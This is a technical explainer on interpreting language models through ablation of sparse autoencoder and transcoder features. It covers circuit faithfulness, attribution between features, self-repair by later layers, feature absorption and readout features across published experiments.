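The parenthesis and acronym features were clearly necessary on these prompts. For "NET", the control did as much damage as removing the path, so the drop is not evidence that the model was using features for words in C. The evidence is stronger for the token "iti", which lost 10.4 points without the path and only 1.9 in the control.

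The same features failed the test of sufficiency. Removing everything except these features turned the output into nonsense, and the author concludes that the paths can't be complete circuits in the strongest sense. But this test is very demanding. With nearly all features gone, the residual stream is unlike anything the model produces by itself, so the output might have collapsed regardless of what the paths contribute.

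Marks and colleagues use a gentler and more graded test. For a set of features $C$, which they call a circuit, they set everything outside $C$ to its average over the task's sentences instead of to zero. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average score on the task, $m(C)$ the score with only the circuit left intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with everything set to its average. If these scores are 3, 2 and 0.5, faithfulness is 1.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.6. The researchers test necessity by applying the same formula to the rest of the model with the circuit ablated. They call this score completeness, and ideally it is 0.

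Circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma 2 2B explained most of the models' performance on subject-verb agreement. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B to explain half of that performance. The researchers scored only the later two thirds of each circuit, because the early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

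Averages still carry information common to all the sentences, such as that a verb comes next. A high faithfulness score therefore shows that the circuit is sufficient for choosing between singular and plural once the model has that information, but not that the circuit could produce a verb without it.

### From a positive result to a conclusion

For a residual SAE feature with a baseline value of zero, the argument from an ablation to a conclusion has four premises:

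1. On these inputs, the stream after layer $l$ contained $z\,d$, the feature's activation times its decoder direction.
2. The researcher subtracted $z\,d$ and edited nothing else.
3. The behaviour changed.
4. Subtracting an irrelevant vector of similar size would not have changed it as much.

A change in behaviour therefore shows that the behaviour on these inputs depended on that content at that layer. An error-preserving ablation guarantees that the researcher edits only that content, but a control is needed to rule out general damage, as the case of "NET" shows. The conclusion holds whichever component wrote the content.

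Ablating a transcoder feature can show that the behaviour on these inputs depended on a specific part of this MLP's output, provided that the output actually contained $z\,d$. This conclusion is more specific about the source than the one from a residual-stream autoencoder, but its premise is riskier because the transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input. If the transcoder predicts $2B$ where the MLP adds no $B$, the reconstruction error contains $-2B$, and removing the feature leaves $-2B$ in the MLP's output. The behaviour may then change because the researcher has added something new. It's worth checking that the real output has a component along $d$ before interpreting the result, although overlapping features can make that check inexact.

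Neither argument identifies the content. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model that refuses a request does so because it represents the request as toxic or because the request mentions a demographic group. If a feature labelled "toxicity" responds to mentions of such groups, ablating it could stop the refusal, as one would expect if the label were correct. Distinguishing the two explanations requires inputs with only one of these properties, such as a friendly message that mentions a group and an abusive one that doesn't.

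An ablation also shows a feature's effect only on the behaviour that the researcher measured. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may have an "Austin" feature at the word "Texas", and ablating this feature may prevent the model from producing "Austin". That would not show that the feature causes the model to produce "is", which the model could predict without using that feature. Under the paper's definition, a feature is evidence of planning only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it, so the two effects need separate measurements.

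### Information that attention has moved

Attention is a hard test of both conclusions because it brings content to a position where no MLP has written it. For example, "The girls that the teacher sees" should continue with "have". Suppose a layer-8 attention head copies "the subject is plural" from "girls" to "sees", and the layer-10 MLP at "sees" uses this to raise the score of "have".

Ablating a residual SAE feature for the plural subject at the token "sees" after layer 9 makes the model choose "has" instead of "have". A researcher can conclude that the behaviour depended on that content at layer 9, but would be wrong to add that layer 9 worked out the subject's number, because that layer only passed it on.

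Ablating the layer-10 transcoder feature can also make the model choose "has", which would show that the answer depended on what the MLP wrote to the residual stream. But this ablation leaves the copied information in the stream, because no MLP at "sees" wrote it. If the head's output also raised the score of "have" directly, without passing through an MLP, transcoder ablation at this position could not remove that contribution.

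A researcher can sometimes get around this by ablating at the source. If an early MLP wrote "plural" at the word "girls", removing that output leaves the head less to copy, and the total effect includes all the resulting changes at "sees". This doesn't work if the information came straight from the embedding of "girls", since no MLP wrote it, but a residual SAE at that position can still have a feature for it.

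Transcoder features can also influence where attention goes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Their graph of links between features traced the answer "B" back to the letter in the list of options, but could not show why the model chose that letter. They then found three features that seem to fire on correct answers to such questions, and interventions showed that these features matter. The researchers suspect that the features help attention find the right option, but stress that much of this is conjecture. If they are right, an MLP's write can be necessary because it directs an attention head, even though the head's own output is not part of any transcoder feature.

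To find out whether an MLP supplied a residual feature, one can encode the stream with and without the MLP's output. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, compute

$$\Delta z = z(r) - z(r - y)$$

where $r$ is the stream after the layer and $y$ the MLP's output. In the amplification example, in which the MLP raises $6A$ to $8A$, this gives $8 - 6 = 2$. The other 6 units came from elsewhere, and the subtraction doesn't reveal whether attention, an earlier MLP or the embedding wrote them. The author of *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* faced this question too. None of the strong paths on "Copyright (C" reaches back to the embedding layer, and the author suspects that attention layers wrote the features in, but ablating residual features could not settle it.

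### Links between transcoder features

So far, each ablation has connected one feature with the model's output. To explain a behaviour, researchers also want to know which features cause which others. The first section gave the formula that Dunefsky and colleagues use for links between transcoder features. Their derivation shows why one factor in that formula is the same for every input.

Take feature $i$ in an early layer, with activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer, with encoder vector $e_j$ and bias $b_j$. At one token position, the later feature's activation is

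$$z_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x' + b_j)$$

where $x'$ is the residual stream entering the later MLP. As long as feature $j$ is active, ReLU has no effect, and what matters is the dot product $e_j \cdot x'$. The stream $x'$ is the sum of the embedding and all earlier writes, so the dot product is a sum as well, with one term for each write. The early MLP's term is $e_j \cdot y$. If its transcoder is accurate, one can replace $y$ with the transcoder's output:

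$$e_j \cdot y \approx e_j \cdot \left(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k z_k\,d_k\right)$$

The part that belongs to feature $i$ is then

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The *transcoder attribution* from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is $z_i (d_i \cdot e_j)$, the amount that feature $i$ contributes to feature $j$'s input. If $z_i = 3$ and $d_i \cdot e_j = 0.4$, the contribution is 1.2. When feature $j$'s activation is 2, removing that contribution reduces it to 0.8. When its activation is only 1, it drops by 1 rather than 1.2, because ReLU's output can't go below zero.

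The first factor changes with every prompt, but the second consists of two learned vectors and contains no prompt at all. (Normalisation still brings in a number that depends on the prompt, unless the researcher fixes the divisor.)

Now suppose that the two features belong to SAEs on either side of an MLP. The early feature can affect the late one through the MLP's neurons, and the corresponding attribution is

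$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor measures how much the MLP's output changes when the early feature changes, and this depends on which neurons are active. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(A - C)$ and writes $B$. If the input contains $3A$ and no $C$, each extra unit of $A$ produces another unit of $B$. If the input contains $3A + 5C$, the neuron is inactive and a little more $A$ changes nothing. The SAE features are the same in both cases, but the link between them is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

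Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a feature for Polish surnames. An ablation on one input may show that this feature activates another feature after the MLP, but it doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature ever fires without activating it. Averaging over many inputs gives the overall effect but hides the effect on any single input.

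A transcoder keeps the nonlinearity but moves the condition "$A$ but not $C$" into a feature's encoder, where it determines $z_i$. An active feature always writes in the same direction, so the second factor can stay fixed.

Because the fixed factor can be read from the weights, Dunefsky and colleagues could work out what a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small responds to without reading any text. They knew which features were active on some hidden prompts, and the weights connected these features with semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years. From this they guessed that the layer-8 feature fires on semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most did include examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

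A large fixed factor doesn't mean the model ever uses the link. Millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap by accident. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, a significant proportion of even the largest positive products joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. The researchers call this interference and reduce it by giving more weight to pairs that fire together. This weighting makes the ranking depend heavily on the statistics of the text, and it handles inhibition poorly because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it.

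The fixed factor also applies only within one token position. When a head carries feature $i$'s write from another position to feature $j$, the contribution becomes

$$s \; z_i \,\left(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, d_i\right)$$

where $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies and $s$ is the attention weight between the two positions. The bracket is still fixed, but $s$ depends on the prompt, and the calculation takes it as given.

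### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues include attention in their *sparse feature circuits* by using separate SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. They split each of these vectors into features and a reconstruction error, and treat every feature and error at each token position as a node in a graph. The features and error add up to the original vector, so the starting graph includes all of the model's computation.

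Measuring every node's total effect would take one run per node. The researchers therefore estimate it from the gradient of $m$, that is, from how steeply $m$ changes as the node's value changes. To estimate the effect of replacing a node's value on one sentence, $a_{\text{clean}}$, with its value on a contrasting sentence, $a_{\text{patch}}$, they can use

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m \,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

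This estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes at once. It works well in most of the model but underestimates effects in the layer-0 MLP and the early residual stream, where the slope at a single point predicts the effect poorly. In their experiments, the researchers instead average the slope over ten points between the two values, which is slower but more accurate. They keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, then estimate the links between them in a similar way.

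These links are averages over a chosen set of inputs, because the gradient through an MLP changes from input to input. But the circuits do cover information that attention has moved. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", both Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B have features that detect the subject's number and features that promote the matching verb form. Other features mark where a phrase or relative clause begins and ends, and help carry the number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that keep track of the main noun's number throughout the phrase. These circuits were chosen to be small enough to read, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they leave most of the behaviour unexplained, though they show real parts of the mechanism.

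Removing the residual-stream SAEs' error nodes severely disrupted the models, while removing those of the attention and MLP SAEs did less harm. Some of the behaviour therefore depends on content that no feature represents. Each error node is a whole vector that can contain a lot of information, so counting it as one node makes a circuit look smaller than it is. For this reason, the researchers report faithfulness with and without error nodes.

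They also used circuits to settle the question about the biography classifiers described in the first section, whose training data contained only male professors and female nurses. The circuits had 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. The researchers considered 55 and 43 of these, respectively, irrelevant to profession, based on the texts that activate them and the words they promote, and set them to zero. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

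| Classifier | Agreement with profession | Agreement with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Pythia, 55 features zeroed | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| Pythia, 55 random features zeroed | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemma, original | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemma, 43 features zeroed | 76.0% | 51.5% |

The classifiers had relied mostly on gender, and they depended on these features to do so. In Gemma, the ablation also made the classifier worse at identifying professions, but retraining the final layer on the original one-sided data raised accuracy to 95.0% without restoring the bias. The ablated features came from different kinds of component, so the result doesn't show how much of the gender information came from MLPs and how much from attention.

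### Testing paths by ablation

An attribution graph may indicate that feature A excites feature B, which then changes the output. If so, ablating A should reduce B's activation, and ablating B should change the output. Both could happen even if A affects the output through a different path. To measure how much of A's influence passes through B, the researcher has to ablate A while holding B at its original activation. Published studies differ in how many of these experiments they include.

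Dunefsky and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". Layer-0 features for two-digit numbers connect, through one attention head in layer 9, to layer-10 features that promote later years. The ablation tested only the layer-10 features. The researchers ranked these transcoder features by how much their activations varied across 100 prompts, one for each starting year from 1700 to 1799. They kept the top $k$, set the others to zero, and measured how strongly the model still favoured later years. They did the same with neurons.

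With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance. That feature raises the scores of all years about equally, and the researchers also report results without it. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, but even the full transcoder did not recover all of it. This is good evidence that a few features are nearly sufficient for layer 10's part in the task, provided the rest of the model is intact. The evidence for the earlier steps, including the attention head's, comes from attribution.

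Ameisen and colleagues tested more of the steps in a path in their 18-layer model, which completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In their graph, features at "plays" and "sport" promote the names of sports in general. Features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activate features for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". The Michael Jordan features also influence the output through attention heads alone.

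Suppressing the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other group. The two groups therefore work in parallel, and neither mainly causes the other. They don't seem to be substitutes either, since suppressing one would then have reduced the score only slightly. Suppressing the intermediate basketball features also had a large effect on the answer, as the graph predicts. The experiment did not hold these features fixed while suppressing the Michael Jordan group, so it doesn't measure how much of that group's effect on the answer bypasses them.

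The same researchers checked their graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They calculated one feature's influence on another by multiplying the link strengths along each path and summing over all paths. They then ablated every feature with constrained patching and recorded the change in later features. Predicted influence and measured change had a rank correlation of 0.72. Influence summed over all paths also predicted the effect on the output better than direct links did, which suggests that the longer paths correspond to something in the model. But the calculation ignores signs, so the correlation doesn't show that the graphs correctly predict whether one feature excites or inhibits another. Some of the agreement for direct links is also automatic because attention patterns were held fixed. Mechanistic faithfulness concerns how well a graph's predictions hold up many layers later.

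*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* comes closest to separating the routes. Its main task is to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which is correct only if the next word will be "accountant". In the Qwen 3 models, transcoder features for the planned word are active at "is". The graphs suggest that these features excite others that promote "a" or "an".

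The researchers zeroed the planning features on sentences that a model had completed correctly and multiplied them by 5 on sentences it had got wrong. Zeroing reduced the probability of the correct article and multiplying raised it considerably, but almost only where the answer was "an". There was hardly any effect where the answer was "a", presumably because the models produce this more common article by default. The planning features are thus necessary for some inputs of the task and not for others, which an average over both would have hidden. In the control, zeroing random active features occasionally hurt performance too, but multiplying them never improved it.

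The planning features could have produced this result without any planning, if the decoder direction for "accountant" happened to raise the score of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers repeated both interventions with the model's other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the features now did harm as often as it helped. Most of the total effect therefore passes through other features. The researchers conclude that the features for "a" and "an" play an important role, and the graphs support this conclusion, but freezing all the other features at once can't single those out. A further run with only the article features frozen would show how much of the effect passes through them.

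Droste and colleagues (2026) tested links between features on a much larger scale, but did not measure effects on the model's output. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M after layers 7 and 8, and another on the output of layer 8's MLP. They then searched 20 million tokens for triples in which a feature $s$ in the stream and a feature $u$ in the MLP's output together predict a feature $t$ in the stream after layer 8. To test a triple, they removed $u$'s contribution from the MLP's output wherever $s$ and $u$ were both active, encoded the edited stream and measured the change in $t$. They counted a change as strong if it was at least twice $t$'s standard deviation.

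Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 passed. Researchers often match features across layers by the cosine between their decoder directions, but this would have missed most of the triples that passed. In 88.0% of the strong triples, neither $s$ nor $u$ had a cosine of 0.7 or more with $t$. A partial check on Gemma 3 4B, covering only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, gave 53.6%.

Droste and colleagues interpret the missed triples as cases in which the MLP's write acts in combination with what the stream already contains. Part of the mismatch may have a simpler cause. No layer of the model operates between the removal of $u$ and the measurement of $t$, so the input to $t$'s encoder falls by exactly $z_u\,(d_u \cdot e_t)$. Like a transcoder attribution, this quantity depends on the dot product of a decoder direction and an *encoder* vector. The cosine between two decoder directions is a different quantity,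 so it would be an unreliable guide even if $s$ played no part.

A smaller experiment in the same study does measure an effect that passes through the MLP. The researchers ablated $s$ in the stream after layer 7 and measured $u$ in the layer-8 MLP's output. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 3,765 showed a strong effect, so for those pairs the MLP's output did depend on what was already in the stream. The proportion is probably lower among ordinary pairs, because the highest-ranked pairs were the most likely to be linked.

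## What an unchanged behaviour shows

When ablating a feature leaves the model's answer unchanged, this shows only that the model could still produce the answer on these inputs without the feature's contribution at this layer and token position. It doesn't show that the model normally makes no use of the feature, because the same information may have come from elsewhere, or later layers may have made up for the loss.

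Behaviour sometimes stays the same after ablation because the test missed the feature's effect. The feature may be inactive on the test prompts, in which case ablation removes nothing. Counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. If the right answer's score leads by 5 and the feature contributes 2 of that, ablation reduces the lead to 3 and the answer stays the same. These explanations are worth checking first, by measuring the feature's activation and the change in the scores.

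| Why the behaviour may survive | Ablation affected | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Other layers write the same content | Mainly transcoder | Ablate matching features in all those layers, or a residual SAE feature after them |
| Several features share the concept, or a narrower feature has absorbed it | Both | Ablate the features together |
| Later layers compensate | Both | Freeze the later components, or ablate them too |
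| The feature only reads out a decision | Both, probably residual SAE more | Ablate what came before it, and steer the feature |

### Copies in other layers and positions

Transcoder ablation removes only what one MLP adds to the residual stream, so the same content from other layers remains. Suppose the embedding supplies 3 units of $A$, and the MLPs in layers 4, 7 and 9 each independently add 2 more. The stream holds $9A$, and a later neuron needs 5 units to fire. Ablating any one of the three transcoder features leaves $7A$, so a researcher who tests them one at a time gets three null results. Ablating all three leaves $3A$, and the neuron stops firing. A residual SAE feature after layer 9 captures all 9 units, so ablating that one feature is enough to stop the neuron from firing.

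Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features. If each feature reinforces the same content, ablating one may well leave the behaviour unchanged, and that null result would be only weak evidence about the path as a whole.

Ablating a residual-stream SAE feature at one token position can also leave behaviour unchanged if attention has already copied the information to another position. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and ablated SAE features at the word's position. Past layer 17 this had little effect, because attention had already moved the information about the letter to the final position. To account for such a copy, a researcher has to ablate in earlier layers or at the position that received it.

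### Ablating several layers at once

The obvious remedy for copies is to ablate in several layers during one run. But residual SAEs at different layers also duplicate one another, since much of what the stream holds at layer 12 was already there at layer 6. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, try to remove the duplication during training. They choose a few layers and fit a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts the stream $h'$ at each chosen layer from the stream $h$ at the previous one. The later SAE then trains only on what this map fails to predict:

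$$h' - (Ah + c)$$

Here $A$ is a fitted matrix and $c$ a fitted vector. The researchers call the result a residualized SAE, or ReSAE.

The main test replaces the residual stream at all the chosen layers with the dictionaries' reconstructions and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The Pythia-1.4B test used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. When each dictionary received the stream from an untouched run, ReSAEs gave a lower prediction loss than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level. With 320 active features, the ReSAE loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model. When later dictionaries received a stream already changed by earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features and ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320. In this harder setting on Gemma 2 9B, ReSAEs added between 0.74 and 1.09 to the loss, roughly half the 1.59 to 2.37 that ordinary SAEs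 added.

Poduval and colleagues also replaced all the layers at once and compared the added loss with the sum of the losses added by replacing each layer alone. For ordinary SAEs, the joint loss was far below the sum, especially with few active features, so single-layer results were a poor guide to it. For ReSAEs with at least 80 active features, the joint loss was much closer to the sum.

The results were mixed when the researchers ablated features instead of replacing the stream. One test ablates features associated with a concept and checks whether a classifier for that concept changes while classifiers for other concepts do not. When the researchers ablated the same number of features at every chosen layer of Pythia, ReSAEs did better with up to 160 active features and about equally well with 320. In Gemma, they scored 0.252 against 0.220.

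The test with results unfavourable to the method is called spurious correlation removal. As in the biography experiment of Marks and colleagues, a researcher ablates features for a misleading attribute and checks whether the classifier then relies on the right one. Higher scores are better, and a negative score means the ablation did more harm than good. The table gives the average scores for Pythia, first with a fixed number of features ablated in total across all four layers, then with that number ablated in each layer.

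| Dictionary and ablation | 40 active features | 80 active features | 160 active features | 320 active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, across layers | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| ReSAE, across layers | 0.032 | 0.002 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| SAE, in each layer | 0.028 | 0.007 | −0.013 | −0.043 |
| ReSAE, in each layer | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.124 | −0.077 |

Ordinary SAEs outperformed ReSAEs in all eight comparisons. Poduval and colleagues suggest that jointly ablating ReSAE features can also remove signal that the classifier needs. Ordinary SAEs also scored worse when features were ablated in every layer, though this removed four times as many features. Ablating more layers removes more copies of the same information, but it also does more unrelated damage, which may be what finally breaks the behaviour.

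ReSAEs also have some of the transcoder's weakness. Their features represent what is new since the last chosen layer, so ablating one feature at a single layer should leave the older content in the stream.

### Split and absorbed features

A dictionary may have no single feature for the concept a researcher has in mind. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Ablating one of them has no effect on words that activate only the other. In other cases, several features are active together and each carries part of the content. If three features each contribute 3 units and a later neuron needs 5 to activate, ablating any one of them leaves 6, which is still enough.

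Induction in Gemma 2 2B seems to be spread out in this way. An induction prompt contains a word A followed by B, and later A again, and the model should continue with B. One test on 2,000 such prompts ranked the features of a layer-12 residual SAE by how much more active they were on these prompts than on matched controls, then ablated the top ones together. Before ablation, the model's accuracy was about 58% with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the residual stream.

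| Features ablated | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 10.1 |

Ablating 50 random features lowered accuracy by less than one point. The top five features account for about half a point each on average, or ten prompts in 2,000, so ablating any one of them alone could easily have looked like a null result. With the top 50 ablated, the model was still right about 48% of the time. Other features may support the remaining correct answers, or later layers may recompute the copied word. The exact numbers are uncertain, because ablating the top 50 features in SAEs trained from two other random seeds lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points.

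Other behaviours depend on fewer features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that, on tasks a model has to infer from its prompt, ablating features jointly lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by between 4.3 and 82.1 points. In one case, ablating nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similarly active random features left it at 93.6% on average. A null result for a single feature doesn't show whether a behaviour depends on few features or many, but ablating progressively larger groups does.

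Absorption is harder to spot than splitting. Chanin and colleagues studied a layer-3 feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on most words starting with S. It does not activate on "short", although the model can identify that word's first letter. Another feature, which activates on variants of "short", also encodes the first letter.

This happens because the sparsity penalty favours fewer active features. Representing "short" with separate features would take two, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". If the "short" feature's decoder direction already includes some of the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can reconstruct the activation just as well with that feature alone. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small artificial dataset with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but merged two of them in this way when one occurred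 only together with the other.

The model uses the first letter of "short" when spelling it, but ablating the "starts with S" feature on that word doesn't show this, because the ablation removes nothing. The "short" feature carries the first-letter information, although its label doesn't mention it. Ablating that feature had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's answer, and the effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature's contribution. A researcher who trusted the labels and ablated only the "starts with S" feature might wrongly conclude that the model spells without using first letters.

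Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, with more of it in wider and sparser ones. The tests did not include transcoders, but transcoder training also rewards sparsity, so there is little reason to expect transcoders to be free of absorption.

Splitting also depends on the dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image model, notes that one SAE's feature may correspond to several features in another SAE trained on the same layer. A null result for a feature therefore may not hold for the same concept in a different SAE.

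Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much dictionaries can differ in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They ablated residual SAE features that each stand for a single word. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 88% of these ablations lowered the model's final score for the word. They also converted the edited stream directly into word scores at the layer of the ablation, before any later layer could affect the result. The word's rank stayed within twice its old value for 98% of the Llama features, but for only 62% to 71% of the features in the two Gemma 2 models.

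Later layers can't explain the stable ranks, because none had run yet. The rest of the stream at that layer must have supported the word well enough to keep its rank. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained. But they tested the Llama SAEs only on Llama-type models, so the difference may also come from how redundantly the models represent words.

Joint ablation requires knowing which features belong together. If a researcher knows only the concept's direction, projecting that direction out of the residual stream removes it from every feature at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this after finding that ablating single units in a modified MLP changed predictions negligibly, by less than 0.001 nats, which it interprets as "redundancy, not irrelevance". However, if the projection changes the behaviour, that doesn't show which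 feature mattered.

### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can remove all of the content at a layer and still leave the behaviour intact, because later layers change what they write. Researchers began to describe this effect, which became known as self-repair, systematically in attention heads and whole layers in 2023 and 2024. After a transcoder ablation, later layers can often rebuild the missing output from what remains in the residual stream. Less usable information remains after a residual SAE ablation, but later layers can still use other token positions, related features or the reconstruction error.

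*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known prompt for GPT-2 small, "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name, and "Mary" leads "John" by 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

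Ablating one component at a time can miss a backup. For example, if head P adds 3 to the right answer's score, head Q might add nothing while P is intact but 2.5 when P is ablated. Ablating P alone then lowers the score by only 0.5, and ablating Q alone doesn't change it, but ablating both lowers it by 3. Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model can reliably distinguish a completely dormant backup like Q from an irrelevant component.

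Their test therefore measures each candidate twice, once with the primary components in place and once with them removed:

$$\text{score}(Q) = \text{effect of ablating } Q \text{ without } P \;-\; \text{effect of ablating } Q \text{ with } P$$

For Q this gives $2.5 - 0 = 2.5$. For an irrelevant head it gives zero. (The actual method measures effects by how far they shift the whole distribution over next tokens, so it doesn't require the right answer.) On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score identified the eight known backups at 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage reduced recovery to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these three heads in particular, not to damage in general.

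They applied the test to heads, but it works for any component whose contribution to the stream can be subtracted, including SAE and transcoder features. A researcher can also ablate a feature while freezing later components at their original outputs. Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads they had found, and the lead for "Mary" fell sharply. If an ablation changes the behaviour only when later components are frozen, those components were compensating.

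*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components were already opposing the ablated one before the ablation, so compensation need not involve a backup switching on. Suppose a feature adds 4 to an answer's score, and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the feature adds. The feature's net contribution is 2. Ablating it removes both the 4 and the neuron's $-2$, so the score falls by only 2. The neuron appears to compensate for the ablation, although it follows the same rule before and after.

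To distinguish these explanations, one can weaken the component in steps instead of removing it. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal drops below some level, while an opposing component should respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues tried this on true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They varied the strength of the one or two neurons that carried about half of each judgement and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed. A straight line with a reliable slope fitted the responses of 68 units, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The lines also predicted the units' contributions at intermediate strengths held out from the fit, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

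This is good evidence that standing opposition is common, but not that it accounts for all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so they could easily have missed dormant backups. Another smooth curve might also have fitted the intermediate strengths. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both mechanisms in Pythia-410M. As the first ten heads that retrieve a piece of information are removed one by one, backup components contribute more, and other heads that had been suppressing the copied word gradually stop.

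With standing opposition, the fall of 2 is the feature's total effect and the 4 is its direct effect, so the model depends on the feature less than the direct effect suggests. With a dormant backup, the effect is small only while the backup is available, and could be larger on prompts where it isn't.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that zeroing a component and setting it to its mean usually weaken the signal by different amounts. One method can therefore reveal an effect that the other misses. In the induction experiment, zeroing one layer-12 attention head lowered the main induction feature's activation by 57%, while setting the head to its mean output raised the activation by 7%.

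### Features that only read out a decision

A null result sometimes correctly indicates that a feature doesn't contribute to the behaviour. Suppose that by layer 12 a model has written enough into the residual stream to favour "are" over "is". At layer 15, a residual SAE has a feature that activates whenever "are" comes next, but its direction doesn't affect the output scores and no later layer uses it. Ablating the feature changes nothing, even though it predicts the answer perfectly.

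A residual SAE has to reconstruct everything in the stream, including content that nothing later uses, so it probably has more features that represent unused content than a transcoder does. A transcoder feature represents something that an MLP writes to the stream, but that output may also go unused.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found features close to this description in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a probe (a simple classifier) to identify true statements from the residual stream. Some SAE features had directions that strongly affected the probe. Others strongly affected the model's preference for "True" or "False", as estimated from gradients. Only about 12% of the top features were in both groups.

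Ablating features from both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Ablating an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%. The probe's score shifted much more when the researchers ablated the probe-only features, by 0.24 against 0.05 in relative terms. Most of what these features represent therefore affects the probe's score but makes little difference to the answer, though ablating them still changed more answers than ablating random features.

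The weak effect wasn't due to the features being inactive. The 16 features best aligned with the probe accounted for 13.9% of the residual stream's length, but ablating them changed only about 6% of answers. A set of 16 features from both lists accounted for only 5.7% of the length, and ablating it changed about 12% of answers.

A researcher can test whether a feature only reads out a decision by ablating features in earlier layers and checking whether both the answer and the feature change. If both change, but ablating the feature itself changes neither the answer nor any later feature, the natural explanation is that the feature is a readout. A redundant feature can produce the same pattern, so joint ablation is still necessary.

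But joint ablation can also produce a false null result. Tiwari and colleagues ablated growing numbers of features from both lists. The share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features, then fell to 10% with all 126. The model's average lead for "True" over "False" fell from 2.28 to 0.10, then rose to 1.87. The last 30 features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them cancelled much of the earlier effect. If the researchers had ablated only the full set, they would have badly underestimated the effect of the top features.

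### Steering instead of ablating

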